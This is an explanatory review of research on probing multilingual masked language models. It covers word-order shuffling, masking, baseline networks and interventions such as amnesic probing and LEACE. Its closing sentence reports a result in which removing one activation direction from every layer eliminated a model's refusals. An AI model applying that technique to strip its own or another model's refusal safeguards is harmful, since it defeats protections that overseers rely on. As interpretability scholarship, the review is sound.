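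The floor also complicates their test of whether word endings and word order provide overlapping information. For this test they replaced every word with its dictionary form, such as "book" for "books", and asked for the dictionary form of the masked word. They then combined this with shuffling and measured how far the result differed from simply adding the two losses:

$$I = A_{\text{both}} - (A_{\text{shuffled}} + A_{\text{dictionary}} - A_{\text{normal}})$$

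A positive $I$ means that the two changes together do less harm than their separate losses would suggest, as expected if endings and word order carry overlapping information. For Russian in mBERT, accuracy is 27.6% on normal sentences, 11.9% with dictionary forms and 0.8% with the full shuffle, so the expression in brackets is −14.9%. Accuracy cannot be negative, so $I$ has to be positive here whether or not the information overlaps.

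They therefore also look at the partial shuffle, where $I$ is again positive in English, German, Spanish and Russian. But much of that result depends on adding the losses. If changing the endings and changing the order each independently left a certain share of the correct answers intact, one would multiply those shares instead. The table compares the predictions from adding losses and from multiplying shares with mBERT's actual percentages.

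| Language | Prediction from adding losses | Prediction from multiplying shares | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| German | −0.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 3.5 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Russian | −3.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Multiplying gives a result within a point of the actual figure each time, and for XLM-RoBERTa too. On that scale there is hardly any sign of overlap. The experiment shows that endings and word order both matter for restoring words, but not whether they supply the same information.

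### Why shuffling costs six points in one test and nearly everything in the other

mBERT loses 6.7% of its accuracy in the probing study and more than 90% in the study of masked words. The results don't conflict, because the two tests differ in several ways that all point in the same direction.

In the probing tasks, the target word is visible, and the probe can often read the label from the word's ending alone, which survives any shuffle. Feldman and colleagues hide the target, so all the evidence has to come from the context, which the shuffle disrupts. The shuffle also moves the mask. In one of their examples, "the scientist ▢ the books yesterday", where the missing word is "analyzed", becomes "yesterday the the scientist books ▢", and nothing about the mask's new position suggests a verb.

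The answers also differ in how exact they must be. A probe chooses from a few labels, so even a guess is often right, whereas the model must choose the masked word from a vocabulary of over 100,000 pieces. If a shuffle lowers the probability of the hidden word "letters" from 20% to 2%, while plural nouns together still have a probability of 80%, the model will rarely restore "letters", but a probe could still predict "plural" from the same vector.

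The probing study retrains the probe for the shuffled sentences, while the masked-word test uses the model's original output layer, which was trained on text in normal order.

The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so it isn't known how much each difference contributes. An intermediate experiment would mask the target, shuffle the context and train a new probe for number or case. If the probe stayed well above the majority baseline, the shuffled context would still contain grammatical information that the masked-word test is too strict to detect.

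### Sentences where only the order decides

The labels in the 247 tasks are often visible in the word itself, but an English noun such as "chef" looks the same whether its grammatical role is subject or object. Readers can usually infer the role from the meaning of the words. In "The onion chopped the chef", that inference would be wrong, and only the word order shows that the onion did the chopping. Papadimitriou and colleagues used such sentences to test whether BERT and GPT-2 represent grammatical role when word order alone determines it.

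The researchers trained probes to tell the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary English sentences. Each layer had its own probe, a small network with 64 hidden units. Another probe received only the model's starting vector for the word, without its position, and so had no information about the sentence. The researchers classed a test noun as prototypical if this probe gave its correct role, as with "chef" as a subject, and as non-prototypical otherwise, as with "onion" as a subject.

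For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from the embedding layer onward. For non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the role the word suggested, and the correct role became recoverable only gradually over the first half of the network. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

The probe does poorly on non-prototypical nouns in the early layers partly because these nouns are defined as the ones that a probe on the bare word gets wrong. The improvement in later layers is more informative, because it must come from the rest of the sentence.

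A probe's success at telling subjects from objects could still come from the other words in the sentence rather than their order. To rule this out, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object in real sentences, producing oddities such as "A hand raises her girl". They chose nouns that were both singular or both plural, so that verb agreement would not reveal which was the subject. The original and swapped sentences contain the same words. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns with high accuracy in both versions, so the vectors must reflect word order.

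These fixed probes succeeded even though the swapped sentences were unfamiliar. The model therefore represents the subject of an absurd sentence in much the same way as the subject of an ordinary one.

The vectors might still have recorded only which noun came earlier. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled sentences without moving any word more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on the shuffled sentences. Accuracy remained steady on prototypical nouns but was close to 50% on non-prototypical ones. They conclude that a word's rough position in the sentence isn't enough, and that the model relies on finer details of word order.

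The conclusion is plausible, but the shuffle is more disruptive than it sounds. It can turn "The chef chopped the onion" into "The chopped onion chef the", which reverses the order of the nouns even though no word moves more than two places. This can happen whenever two nouns start no more than three places apart, as they do in many short English clauses. In those sentences the shuffle may destroy even the rough word order. Testing only nouns that start at least four places apart would remove the problem.

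A score near 50% does not mean that no information from the context is left. A probe that relied only on the noun itself would get nearly all the non-prototypical cases wrong, because the researchers chose them that way. Some information from the context may have survived, or some of these nouns may have been borderline cases to begin with.

### How an average hides the effect

Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so they dominate any average. The following invented figures show how much this can hide.

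| Nouns | Share of test set | Normal order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role clear from the words | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Role clear only from the order | 10% | 95% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 90.5% |

The average falls by just 4.5 points, although the probe performs at chance wherever word order matters. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that word order matters little.

The average loss of 5.8 points for mBERT across the 247 tasks could come from a small loss on every sentence or a large loss on a few. Papadimitriou and colleagues' method of sorting sentences would help here too. If the probe on the embedding layer already gives the right label, the word's form is probably enough. Reporting the effect of shuffling separately for the remaining sentences would show how much order matters when the word's form isn't enough.

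### The dispute over models trained on shuffled text

All these experiments shuffle the input of a model trained on normal text. In 2021 and 2022, researchers also argued about what happens when a model is trained on shuffled text.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, asked whether masked language models succeed because they learn grammar or because they learn which words tend to occur together. They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. In milder versions they kept runs of two, three or four words intact. They fine-tuned each model on tasks in normal English and compared it with a model that had seen only normal text.

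Two of the tasks, QNLI and PAWS, show the pattern well. In QNLI, the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In PAWS, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Many PAWS pairs use nearly the same words in a different order, so the task should be hard for a model that can't use word order.

| Training text | QNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 92.45% | 94.49% |
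| Shuffled in runs of four words | 91.65% | 94.26% |
| Shuffled in runs of two words | 90.51% | 93.53% |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.05% | 89.69% |
| Normal order, but no position vectors | 77.59% | 57.22% |
| Words drawn at random from the whole corpus | 66.94% | 58.59% |
| None (random starting weights) | 62.17% | 56.62% |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences was on average only 3.3 points worse than the normal one. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked language models succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together.

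On PAWS, the model without position vectors does hardly better than one with no pretraining, so the task does require word order. The model trained on shuffled text had position vectors and could learn to use them during its further training on normal sentences. Its score of 89.69% shows that a model can learn much of what it needs to know about word order for this task late in training, but not that the finished model works without word order.

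Sinha and colleagues also trained probes to recover sentence structure from the models trained on shuffled text. These models did surprisingly well, in some cases almost matching the normal model. But tests that needed no trained probe showed that they were worse than the normal model at tasks that depend on syntax. A trained probe can thus score well on a model that never saw a sentence in its normal order, which Sinha and colleagues see as a possible flaw in such probes.

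Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter* (2022) that the models trained on shuffled text had kept some information about normal word order. One reason was that the shuffling moved whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. The pieces of a word such as "scrolling" stayed in order, "scroll" and then "ing", so the model could learn from them how adjacent positions are ordered.

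Even when they shuffled subword pieces instead of whole words, some information about word order remained, because sentence length and word frequency are related. A fortieth position, for example, exists only in long sentences, which contain a somewhat different mix of words from short ones. They also found language tasks outside the usual benchmarks that do require word order, often to a degree that models could not learn through fine-tuning.

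Lasri and colleagues, in *Word Order Matters When You Increase Masking* (2022), studied the prediction of masked words itself. They removed the position vectors from masked language models and varied how many tokens they masked. The more they masked, the more the models needed position information, and models without it could not reconstruct it from the words alone. When most of a sentence is visible, only a few arrangements of its words make sense, so position is a much larger part of the evidence when few words are left, as in many of the combinations behind the Shapley values.

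## Controls that separate the model from the data and the probe

Masking the word after a Hindi noun sharply lowers a probe's accuracy on the noun's case, partly because the evidence for case is in the postposition that follows the noun. But the pretrained model also had to pass that evidence on to the noun's vector, and the probe had to learn from 2,000 sentences how to read it. The drop alone doesn't show how much the language, the model and the probe each contributed. To find out more, researchers can change the model or the probe and repeat the test on the same sentences.

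### Networks with random weights

Acs and colleagues ran their tasks on two kinds of untrained network. One kept the trained embedding layer but had random weights in the twelve layers above it, and the other had random weights in every layer. The table compares both with the trained models.

| Network | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Trained embedding layer only | about 80% | 82.2% |
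| Trained embedding layer, random layers above | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Fully random | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Majority baseline | 41.0% | 41.0% |

With a fully random mBERT, the probe still gains 26.0 points over guessing, more than half of the 49.4 points it gains with the trained model. This is possible because the random network keeps the original tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits off the Finnish ending "-ssa", that piece gets the same random starting vector every time, and the probe can learn to associate this vector with location inside something. An average of 67% would therefore not be evidence that mBERT had learned any grammar.

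Because masking the context or shuffling the words barely affects probes of the random networks, Acs and colleagues conclude that these probes rely on word identity, as Zhang and Bowman had argued in 2018 for other untrained networks. Here word identity must mean mainly the identity of the word's last piece rather than of the whole word, because no target in the test set was a target in training. The context has little effect, probably because untrained attention gives all positions nearly equal weight. Every word then receives much the same average of the sentence, which hardly changes when two words are masked or the order changes.

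The most direct test would be to mask the target word in a random network. If the probe relies only on the target's last piece, accuracy should fall almost to the majority baseline. Acs and colleagues ran the other four perturbations on random networks but did not mask the target.

They also report that probes on random networks do about as well as a probe on the embedding layer alone. Their figures don't support this for the networks with trained embeddings. In mBERT, a probe on the embedding layer scores about 80%, and adding random layers lowers this to 73.5%. The random layers evidently obscure some of the information, so comparing trained layers with random ones exaggerates the benefit of training them. The trained layers score 16.9 points higher than the random ones, but only about ten points higher than the embedding layer.

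Acs and colleagues decided against random networks as a baseline because a probe that picks up word identities could make the comparison misleading. This isn't a good reason when measuring accuracy on normal sentences. A baseline should show how accurate a probe can be without pretraining, and much of that accuracy comes from word pieces. The decision makes more sense for the perturbations, since a network that barely uses context can't show where in the sentence the evidence was.

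### A network trained only on the probing data

The main baseline is the small character-level LSTM (long short-term memory network) from the earlier comparisons, which reads a sequence one character at a time and updates a running summary. It has about 40,000 parameters, roughly as many as the probe, and learns all of them from the 2,000 training sentences.

The LSTM is a stronger baseline than a random network because it can learn to use both word endings and context clues. Any performance it reaches is possible without pretraining.

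| Input | LSTM | mBERT | mBERT's lead | Share of the LSTM's errors that mBERT avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentence | 85.0% | 90.4% | 5.4 points | 36% |
| Target masked | 60.2% | 75.8% | 15.6 points | 39% |
| Two words masked on each side | 83.8% | 86.0% | 2.2 points | 14% |
| Shuffled | 83.4% | 84.6% | 1.2 points | 7% |

A small network can learn most of these tasks from word endings when the target is visible. When the target is masked, the LSTM keeps 44% of its gain over guessing and mBERT keeps 70%. The LSTM may have had an advantage, because Acs and colleagues describe masking a word for it by replacing each character, which reveals the word's length, whereas mBERT gets a single mask token.

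Some of the missing knowledge is about individual words. Suppose the masked word is an adjective before the Russian noun "noch'" ("night"). The adjective must be feminine because the noun is, but the noun's spelling doesn't show its gender, and "noch'" may never occur in 2,000 sentences. mBERT was trained on Wikipedia text in which "noch'" appears many times next to adjectives with feminine endings.

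mBERT's lead in points nearly triples when the target is masked, but the share of errors it avoids hardly changes. That share understates mBERT's advantage because some errors are unavoidable once the word is hidden, as in "She put the ▢ in the drawer". In the last two rows, masking nearby words removes most of mBERT's lead, much as shuffling does, which suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining is better use of context.

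A second baseline, fastText, supports this. Its pretrained word vectors are built from short character sequences, and each word has the same vector in every sentence. Probes on these vectors average 83.3%, slightly less than the LSTM. Pretraining that covers only word forms therefore doesn't produce mBERT's lead, although fastText's pretraining was also less extensive.

Neither control fully isolates the effect of pretraining. The random network has mBERT's architecture but no training, while the LSTM is trained but has a different architecture and far fewer parameters. Training mBERT's architecture from scratch on 2,000 sentences would address both problems in principle, but a network of that size would probably learn very little from so few.

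The LSTM also shows which probing scores are weak evidence about the pretrained model. It reaches 87.8% on verb gender, compared with 88.0% for mBERT, and 95.1% on verb number, compared with 95.8%. Nearly all of mBERT's accuracy on these two tasks can therefore be achieved from the probing data alone. The gaps are larger on noun case, where the LSTM gets 78.9% and mBERT 88.8%, and on the gender of proper nouns, where they get 64.2% and 75.6%. The pretrained models have especially large leads on case and gender in Slavic languages, where one ending often serves several cases. The LSTM beats either of them in only eight of the 247 tasks.

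### Changing the probe

A powerful probe might work out the grammatical labels on its own from vectors that encode them only very indirectly. To check this, Acs and colleagues tried four other probes on normal sentences. Two were linear, one had 100 hidden units instead of 50, and one had a second hidden layer. None changed average accuracy by as much as 0.25 points. A weighted sum therefore recovers the labels about as well as a small neural network does, and the probe's complexity explains almost none of its accuracy.

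The amount of training data matters more. Even with 100 sentences the probes do much better than the majority baseline, but accuracy keeps rising up to 2,000. Each score therefore depends partly on how much training data the probe had. The amount of data may matter more for perturbed sentences, where the remaining clues are often subtler, but Acs and colleagues varied it and the probe only on normal sentences.

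Training the whole of mBERT together with the classifier took about 80 times as long and gave 89.2% at best, slightly less than the frozen model. The probing sentences evidently contain too little information to improve on what the model already represents.

### What agreement between models means

Each perturbation has very similar effects on mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, with a correlation across tasks that is close to one. The correlations between perturbations are also similar in the two models. Ács reports that the effects of shuffling and of masking two words on each side of the target have a correlation of 0.96 in mBERT and 0.95 in XLM-RoBERTa, while the effects of shuffling and target masking have a correlation of −0.41 in both. Across all ten pairs of perturbations, the two models' correlations differ by at most 0.13.

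Acs and colleagues take this agreement between models as a sign that the perturbations reveal more about morphology than about the models. For example, the large effect of masking the word after a Hindi noun is mostly due to Hindi itself.

But two models as similar as these could share a bias, so the LSTM is a useful third case. On average, the five perturbations have the same order of severity in all three models: target masking, shuffling, masking both sides, masking the left and masking the right. This supports the linguistic explanation, but five averages are much weaker evidence than a correlation across 247 tasks, and Acs and colleagues don't give that correlation for the LSTM. A newer encoder with a different design, such as ModernBERT, would be a stronger test than a second model of the same generation.

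A pattern of perturbation effects is therefore a poor description of any particular model. If accuracy on Hindi case depends on the next word, the model passes information from the postposition to the noun, which a random network doesn't do to any useful extent. But this doesn't show how the model does it, and a model with quite different internal workings could produce the same pattern.

Comparing models on the same tasks is more likely to show what is specific to each model. Target masking consistently harms mBERT more than XLM-RoBERTa, and a correlation close to one is compatible with this difference in size. Since the sentences and labels are identical, the difference must come from the models, including their tokenizers.

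If the effects mainly reflect grammar, related languages should also show similar effects. The clusters of languages only partly match this prediction. Besides German, the exceptions include Latin, which groups with Romanian more than with the rest of the Romance family, and the two Semitic languages, which almost never appear together. Arabic tends to form its own cluster, while Hebrew often joins Indo-European languages.

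German's reliance on articles may explain its position, but Hebrew's could be an artefact of the method. Hebrew has only four of the fourteen kinds of task, so column averages fill 50 of its 70 values and pull it towards the middle, where most languages are. Similarity between related languages isn't conclusive evidence for grammar either, because they often share an alphabet and many word pieces, so a quirk of the tokenizer could affect them all.

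### Memorised words

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If "keys" is always plural in the training data, the probe can learn that label for "keys" without relying on anything the word shares with other plural nouns. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task checks for this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "keys" might always be A and "letters" always B. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. If it does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its real score is weak evidence about grammar. A probe that does much better on the real labels has high selectivity.

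Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tend to be more selective, which is one reason Acs and colleagues tested them. But a linear probe can still memorise a good deal. When each vector has 768 numbers, the probe can fit any assignment of two labels to 769 vectors, unless the vectors line up in an unusual way.

Acs and colleagues instead rely on using different target words for training and testing. A random-label task would be pointless with this split, because the probe could not learn a new word's label from the training data.

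But the rule applies only to word forms, so Spanish "noche" ("night") could be a target in training and its plural "noches" in the test. Both are feminine, so a probe that had memorised the noun could answer correctly without learning anything general about gender. For number, memorising the noun would lead to the wrong answer, since the two forms have different labels. Dividing the data by dictionary form would prevent this overlap.

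### The same word in two uses

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, train each probe on a single word so that it cannot rely on word identity. For example, English "walk" looks the same as a noun and as a verb, so recognising the word does not help a probe separate its noun uses from its verb uses.

They took their examples from six English collections in Universal Dependencies, with 706,323 words in total. A word form qualified if it occurred at least ten times in each use. This gave 78 forms that can be nouns or verbs, and 49 nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. For each form $i$ and use $c$, they averaged the model's vectors and split the average into four parts:

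$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over everything, $\alpha_i$ is what all uses of "walk" share, $\beta_c$ is what all verbs in the set share, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is whatever is particular to "walk" as a verb.

Memorising is easy for a probe because of the relative sizes of these parts. In the final layer, the word accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation in the vectors, while the difference between the two uses that is common to all words accounts for only 1% to 3%. The part specific to one word in one use accounts for another 2% to 8%, and most of the rest varies with the sentence.

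Houghton and colleagues then asked whether that particular part also distinguishes the two uses. They removed the shared difference between nouns and verbs from every vector. For each word, they trained a linear probe on some of its occurrences and tested it on the others. Both uses were equally frequent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. As a control, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the labels within each word. The table gives the average accuracy for the largest model of each family.

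| Distinction | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | BabyLM, 1.3 billion parameters | 90% | 51% |
| Noun or verb | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 94% | 50% |
| Subject or object | BabyLM, 1.3 billion parameters | 80% | 50% |
| Subject or object | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 84% | 52% |

The shuffled-label control shows that the probes don't do well merely because they have few examples and thousands of numbers per vector. Word identity can't explain the result either, so the information must come from the sentence.

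The probe might still be responding to a trace of the preceding word. "Walk" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "to", and the vector for "walk" could carry over some of the preceding word's vector. Houghton and colleagues tested this by predicting each word's vector from the previous one, using a linear rule trained on other words. In the final layer, the prediction accounted for only 8% to 21% of the part of a word's vector that is specific to one use. Simple carry-over is therefore unlikely to explain most of this part, but it could still explain the probe's accuracy, since a probe may need only a small part of a vector to tell "the" from "to". Removing the predicted part before training the probes would show whether their accuracy depends on it.

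The study covers only English and tests six models, all decoders, but its design would suit masked language models just as well. It is in some ways the reverse of target masking, because the word stays visible in a normal sentence but its form doesn't reveal the feature being probed. Researchers could probe mBERT for the tense of "read" or the case of a German noun without mask tokens or shuffled sentences. Finding enough examples would be difficult, since over 700,000 words of English yielded only 78 suitable noun and verb forms.

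## From changes in the input to claims about internal representations

Researchers who mask words usually want to learn about the model as well as the sentences. Suppose they can still predict the number of "casas" in "las casas" ("the houses") after masking either the noun or the article. They might then make any of three claims:

- Recovery: a new probe can predict the label from the vectors of the altered sentence.
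- Origin: the noun's vector in the normal sentence holds information that came from the masked word.
- Use: the model relies on that information when it predicts words.

A retrained probe tests recovery directly, but not origin or use. Those are claims about how the model processes the normal sentence, and the probe gets no vectors from that sentence.

### Two models that masking can't tell apart

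Two invented models show why a probe that recovers a noun's grammatical number doesn't establish where that information came from. In the sentences given to these models, the noun and its article always agree in number. Let $w$ be the grammatical number marked by the noun's ending and $c$ the grammatical number marked by the article, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Each model's vector at the noun has two components.

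Model A stores the clues from the noun and the article separately. Model B stores grammatical number in one place, and takes it from the noun if the noun is visible and from the article if it isn't.

| Input | Vector in model A | Vector in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sentence | $(w, c)$ | $(w, 0)$ |
| Noun masked | $(0, c)$ | $(c, 0)$ |
| Article masked | $(w, 0)$ | $(w, 0)$ |

A retrained probe would score 100% in all six cases, so its accuracy can't show whether the article contributes to the noun's vector when neither word is masked. In model A it does contribute, but the vector holds both clues, and masking one word leaves the other clue available. In model B, the article affects the vector only when the noun is masked, so masking the noun creates a dependence on the article that the original vector didn't have.

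A fixed probe doesn't distinguish the models either. In model A's normal vectors, the two numbers are always equal, so a probe would usually learn to weight them equally and would still be right when one of them is zero. In model B, the probe would use the first number, which shows the plural whether or not the noun is masked.

BERT's training makes it unlikely to work entirely like model B. Of the words BERT has to predict, training leaves as many unchanged as it replaces with random ones, so the visible ones are wrong about half the time, and the context helps to identify which. But we can't tell from this how much of the context ends up in the vector for "casas".

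A fall in accuracy after masking is better evidence of where information came from than no fall. In Hindi and Urdu, masking the two words after a visible noun lowers accuracy on case far more than masking the two words before it. Both changes add two mask tokens, so disturbance from the masks can't easily explain the difference. The noun's vector in the unmasked sentence must have held information from the words after it.

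Even then, the model may not use the information. Suppose a later layer of model A predicts the adjective in "las casas ▢" using only $w$ from the noun's vector. The article's number is also in the vector, but changing it in the vector would never change the prediction.

### The criticism of probing

In *Probing Classifiers*, one of Belinkov's (2021) main criticisms of the method is that a model may encode a property without using it. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. The score can show that the vectors correlate with a grammatical property, but not that the property affects the model's predictions. Belinkov also points out that the score depends on the probe and on the datasets used to train the model and the probe, as well as on the model.

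The evidence he reviews is mixed. One group found that the easier a property was to extract, the more consistent the model's predictions were with using it. Another found that the layers with the best probing scores were not always the ones that mattered when fine-tuning the model on the same task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes a property that can't help with the task it is trained on. They trained small networks on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one network on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a comparison network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

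They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors. The table gives the results for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Starting word vectors | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on past-tense pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (GloVe) | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Random | 63.75% | 63.07% |

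The probe did equally well whether or not tense could be useful. Most of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, but without them accuracy was still about 13 points above guessing.

The past-tense set probably included some present-tense sentences, because the researchers identified tense with an automatic parser whose labels matched the original probing labels only 89.37% of the time. A test with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less well.

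Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy can't show what information a model relies on. They tested simple networks and left the study of transformers such as BERT for later work. Their argument applies less directly to mBERT, because grammatical number and case help a model predict missing words, and it would be surprising if mBERT didn't use them at all. But a model can benefit from a property without using the copy of it in a particular word's vector.

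### How far the reply reaches

Acs and colleagues respond to both papers with the checks on probes, random networks, fine-tuning and training data that the previous section described. These checks are convincing on one point, that the results don't come mainly from the probe itself.

The fine-tuning check is less secure than the others because its result depends heavily on the training procedure. Training all of mBERT gave 89.2% with one optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) but only 76.2% with another. The researchers acknowledge that better settings might improve the result further.

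None of the checks tests whether the model uses a property, because each measures a classifier's accuracy and not the model's word predictions. A property that the model ignores could pass most of them. Ravichander and colleagues also used separate target words for training and testing, and in their artificial task a more powerful probe wasn't necessarily more accurate, but their probes still found information that the network had no reason to use.

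The perturbation tests have the same limit because they also measure a classifier. Acs and colleagues credit XLM-RoBERTa with "an impressive sensitivity to grammatical regularities". Their results support this claim if it means that the vectors reflect the regularities, but don't show that the model applies those regularities when it predicts a word.

### Looking for context in the normal vector

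To test where the information in a word's vector comes from, researchers can probe the word's normal vector for a property of a different word, as Klafka and Ettinger did with BERT. The test works only if the probed word's own form doesn't reveal that property. In model B, for example, the article contributes nothing to the vector for "casas", but a probe could still predict the number of "las" from that vector because the two words always agree.

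Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what a vector adds to a baseline. Researchers train one probe on the baseline vector $B$ and another on $B$ together with the vector of interest, $R$. For each probe they compute the average loss $L$, which is the mean of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The gain is

$$G = L(B) - L(B, R)$$

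This differs from comparing the two vectors separately. Suppose half the nouns in a test show their number in the ending and half, like "sheep", do not. A probe on the embedding layer gets every noun in the first half right and guesses on the rest, for 75%. Suppose also that a vector from a higher layer has lost the ending but shows the number whenever the context contains a clue, which happens in half the sentences with each kind of noun. A probe on that vector also gets 75%. The difference between the scores is zero, which suggests that the higher layer adds nothing, but a probe with both vectors would get 87.5%.

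Acs and colleagues ran something close to a conditional probe when they concatenated the vectors from all thirteen layers. This probe scored slightly higher than the one on mBERT's weighted sum, and so a little over ten points higher than the one on the embedding layer alone. The concatenated vector is thirteen times as long as a single layer's, so its probe has many more parameters, which may account for some of the improvement. Their layer-by-layer results also agree with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that grammatical information remains available in higher layers than earlier work had suggested.

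The embedding layer supplies only the word's last piece, so a better baseline would be the vector the model produces for the whole word when researchers block attention to all other words. Any gain over this baseline would be good evidence of information from the context.

A gain of zero would not show that the vector lacks the context. In model A, the vector contains $c$, but adding $c$ gains nothing because the noun's ending already gives the number. Conditional probing measures only the information that the context adds beyond what the word already provides.

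### Reconstructing the neighbours

Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, avoid training a probe at all. They use the model's own word predictions to test how much one token's vector contains about the tokens around it. For the sentence "Buddy chased the cat" the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the whole sentence through the model and store the vector for "Buddy" at every layer.
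2. Run the sentence again with mask tokens in place of every word except "Buddy".
3. At each layer, replace the vector for "Buddy" with the stored one.
4. Record the probability $p$ that the model gives to "chased" at the first mask, and do the same for the other words.

For comparison, they take the probability $q$ that the model gives to "chased" when every word is masked and the input contains no information about position. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

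$$\ln\left(\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right)$$

If the stored vector raises the probability from 1% to 10%, the score is about 2.4.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English sentences. The original token was among the model's top ten predictions in 22.1% of cases for BERT, 7.9% for RoBERTa and 8.2% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They infer that a vector holds features of the neighbouring words more often than their exact identity, as Klafka and Ettinger had suggested. Scores were higher for tokens that were close to "Buddy" or had a direct grammatical link to it.

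Higher scores alone don't show that the stored vector contains context, because a word can make its neighbours more likely even when its vector carries no information about the sentence. "States" is a good clue to "United" in any sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the masked sentence with the ordinary starting vector for the visible word, leaving out step 3. This often worked as well as using the stored vector. Stored vectors helped BERT somewhat with pieces of the same word and with some grammatically linked words, but for RoBERTa and DistilBERT they generally made no difference or made the results worse.

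So most of the improvement came from the word itself and its position. In BERT, many of the clearest benefits of context were narrow. Of the 100 token pairs where the stored vectors helped most, 52 involved restoring an apostrophe from a fragment such as "m" or "re", as in "I'm" and "we're".

This result for context is much weaker than those of earlier probing studies, but the procedure may partly explain the difference. Inserting a vector from a full sentence among masks gives the model a combination that was absent from its training. For future work, Kim and colleagues suggest masking only the word to be reconstructed, which would be closer to normal input.

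### Removing a property from the vectors

To test use, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and remove the direction that it reads. If $\mathbf{u}$ is that direction, with length one, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

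Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they repeat the procedure until linear probes no longer succeed. Then they measure how well the model predicts words from the changed vectors. According to Belinkov, they found that a high probing score for a property didn't necessarily mean that removing it made word prediction much worse.

Belinkov contrasts this with 2018 work by Giulianelli and colleagues on subject-verb agreement. They used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's vectors towards the right answer. This had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but it improved them on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can find features that a model uses, which is compatible with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probes don't always do so. The 2018 result also shows that the choice of prediction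 task matters, because few predictions in ordinary text depend on a verb's number and an average over all words can therefore hide the effect.

Even for subject-verb agreement, probing scores are a poor guide to where the relevant information is. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) found that current probing metrics could not identify the words whose vectors matter for agreement. Similarly, Palikhe and colleagues say that the method used in *What do you learn from context?* gives little insight into how individual tokens contribute to a model's decisions.

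Removing grammatical number from the vector also doesn't show which words it came from. In model A's normal sentences, the vector is $(1, 1)$ for plurals and $(-1, -1)$ for singulars. A probe that weights both coordinates equally uses the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing that direction turns both vectors into $(0, 0)$, which erases the noun's clue and the article's clue together. If the model's predictions then got worse, that would show that the model used grammatical number from this vector, but not that it used the article.

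### How reliable the interventions are

Recent studies have tried to make such removals more precise. LEACE (2023) computes a projection directly instead of training a series of probes. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes LEACE as removing all linearly encoded information about a property while disturbing the rest as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses Elazar and colleagues' method with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of the two labels.

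A property can survive linear removal. Suppose a model represents plurals by $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ and singulars by $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, all equally often. The average vector is $(0, 0)$ for both labels, so linear removal leaves the vectors unchanged. A later layer could still distinguish plurals from singulars by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. Unchanged predictions after linear removal therefore don't prove that the model ignores the property.

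Removing information at a single layer can also fail because later layers can restore it. If researchers remove grammatical number from the vector for "casas" in layer 6, attention in layer 7 can bring it back from "las". *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which separates what a probe can decode from what a model's output depends on, cites a 2024 result in which removal worked. A single direction accounted for most of a model's refusals to answer requests, and removing it from every layer eliminated the refusals.

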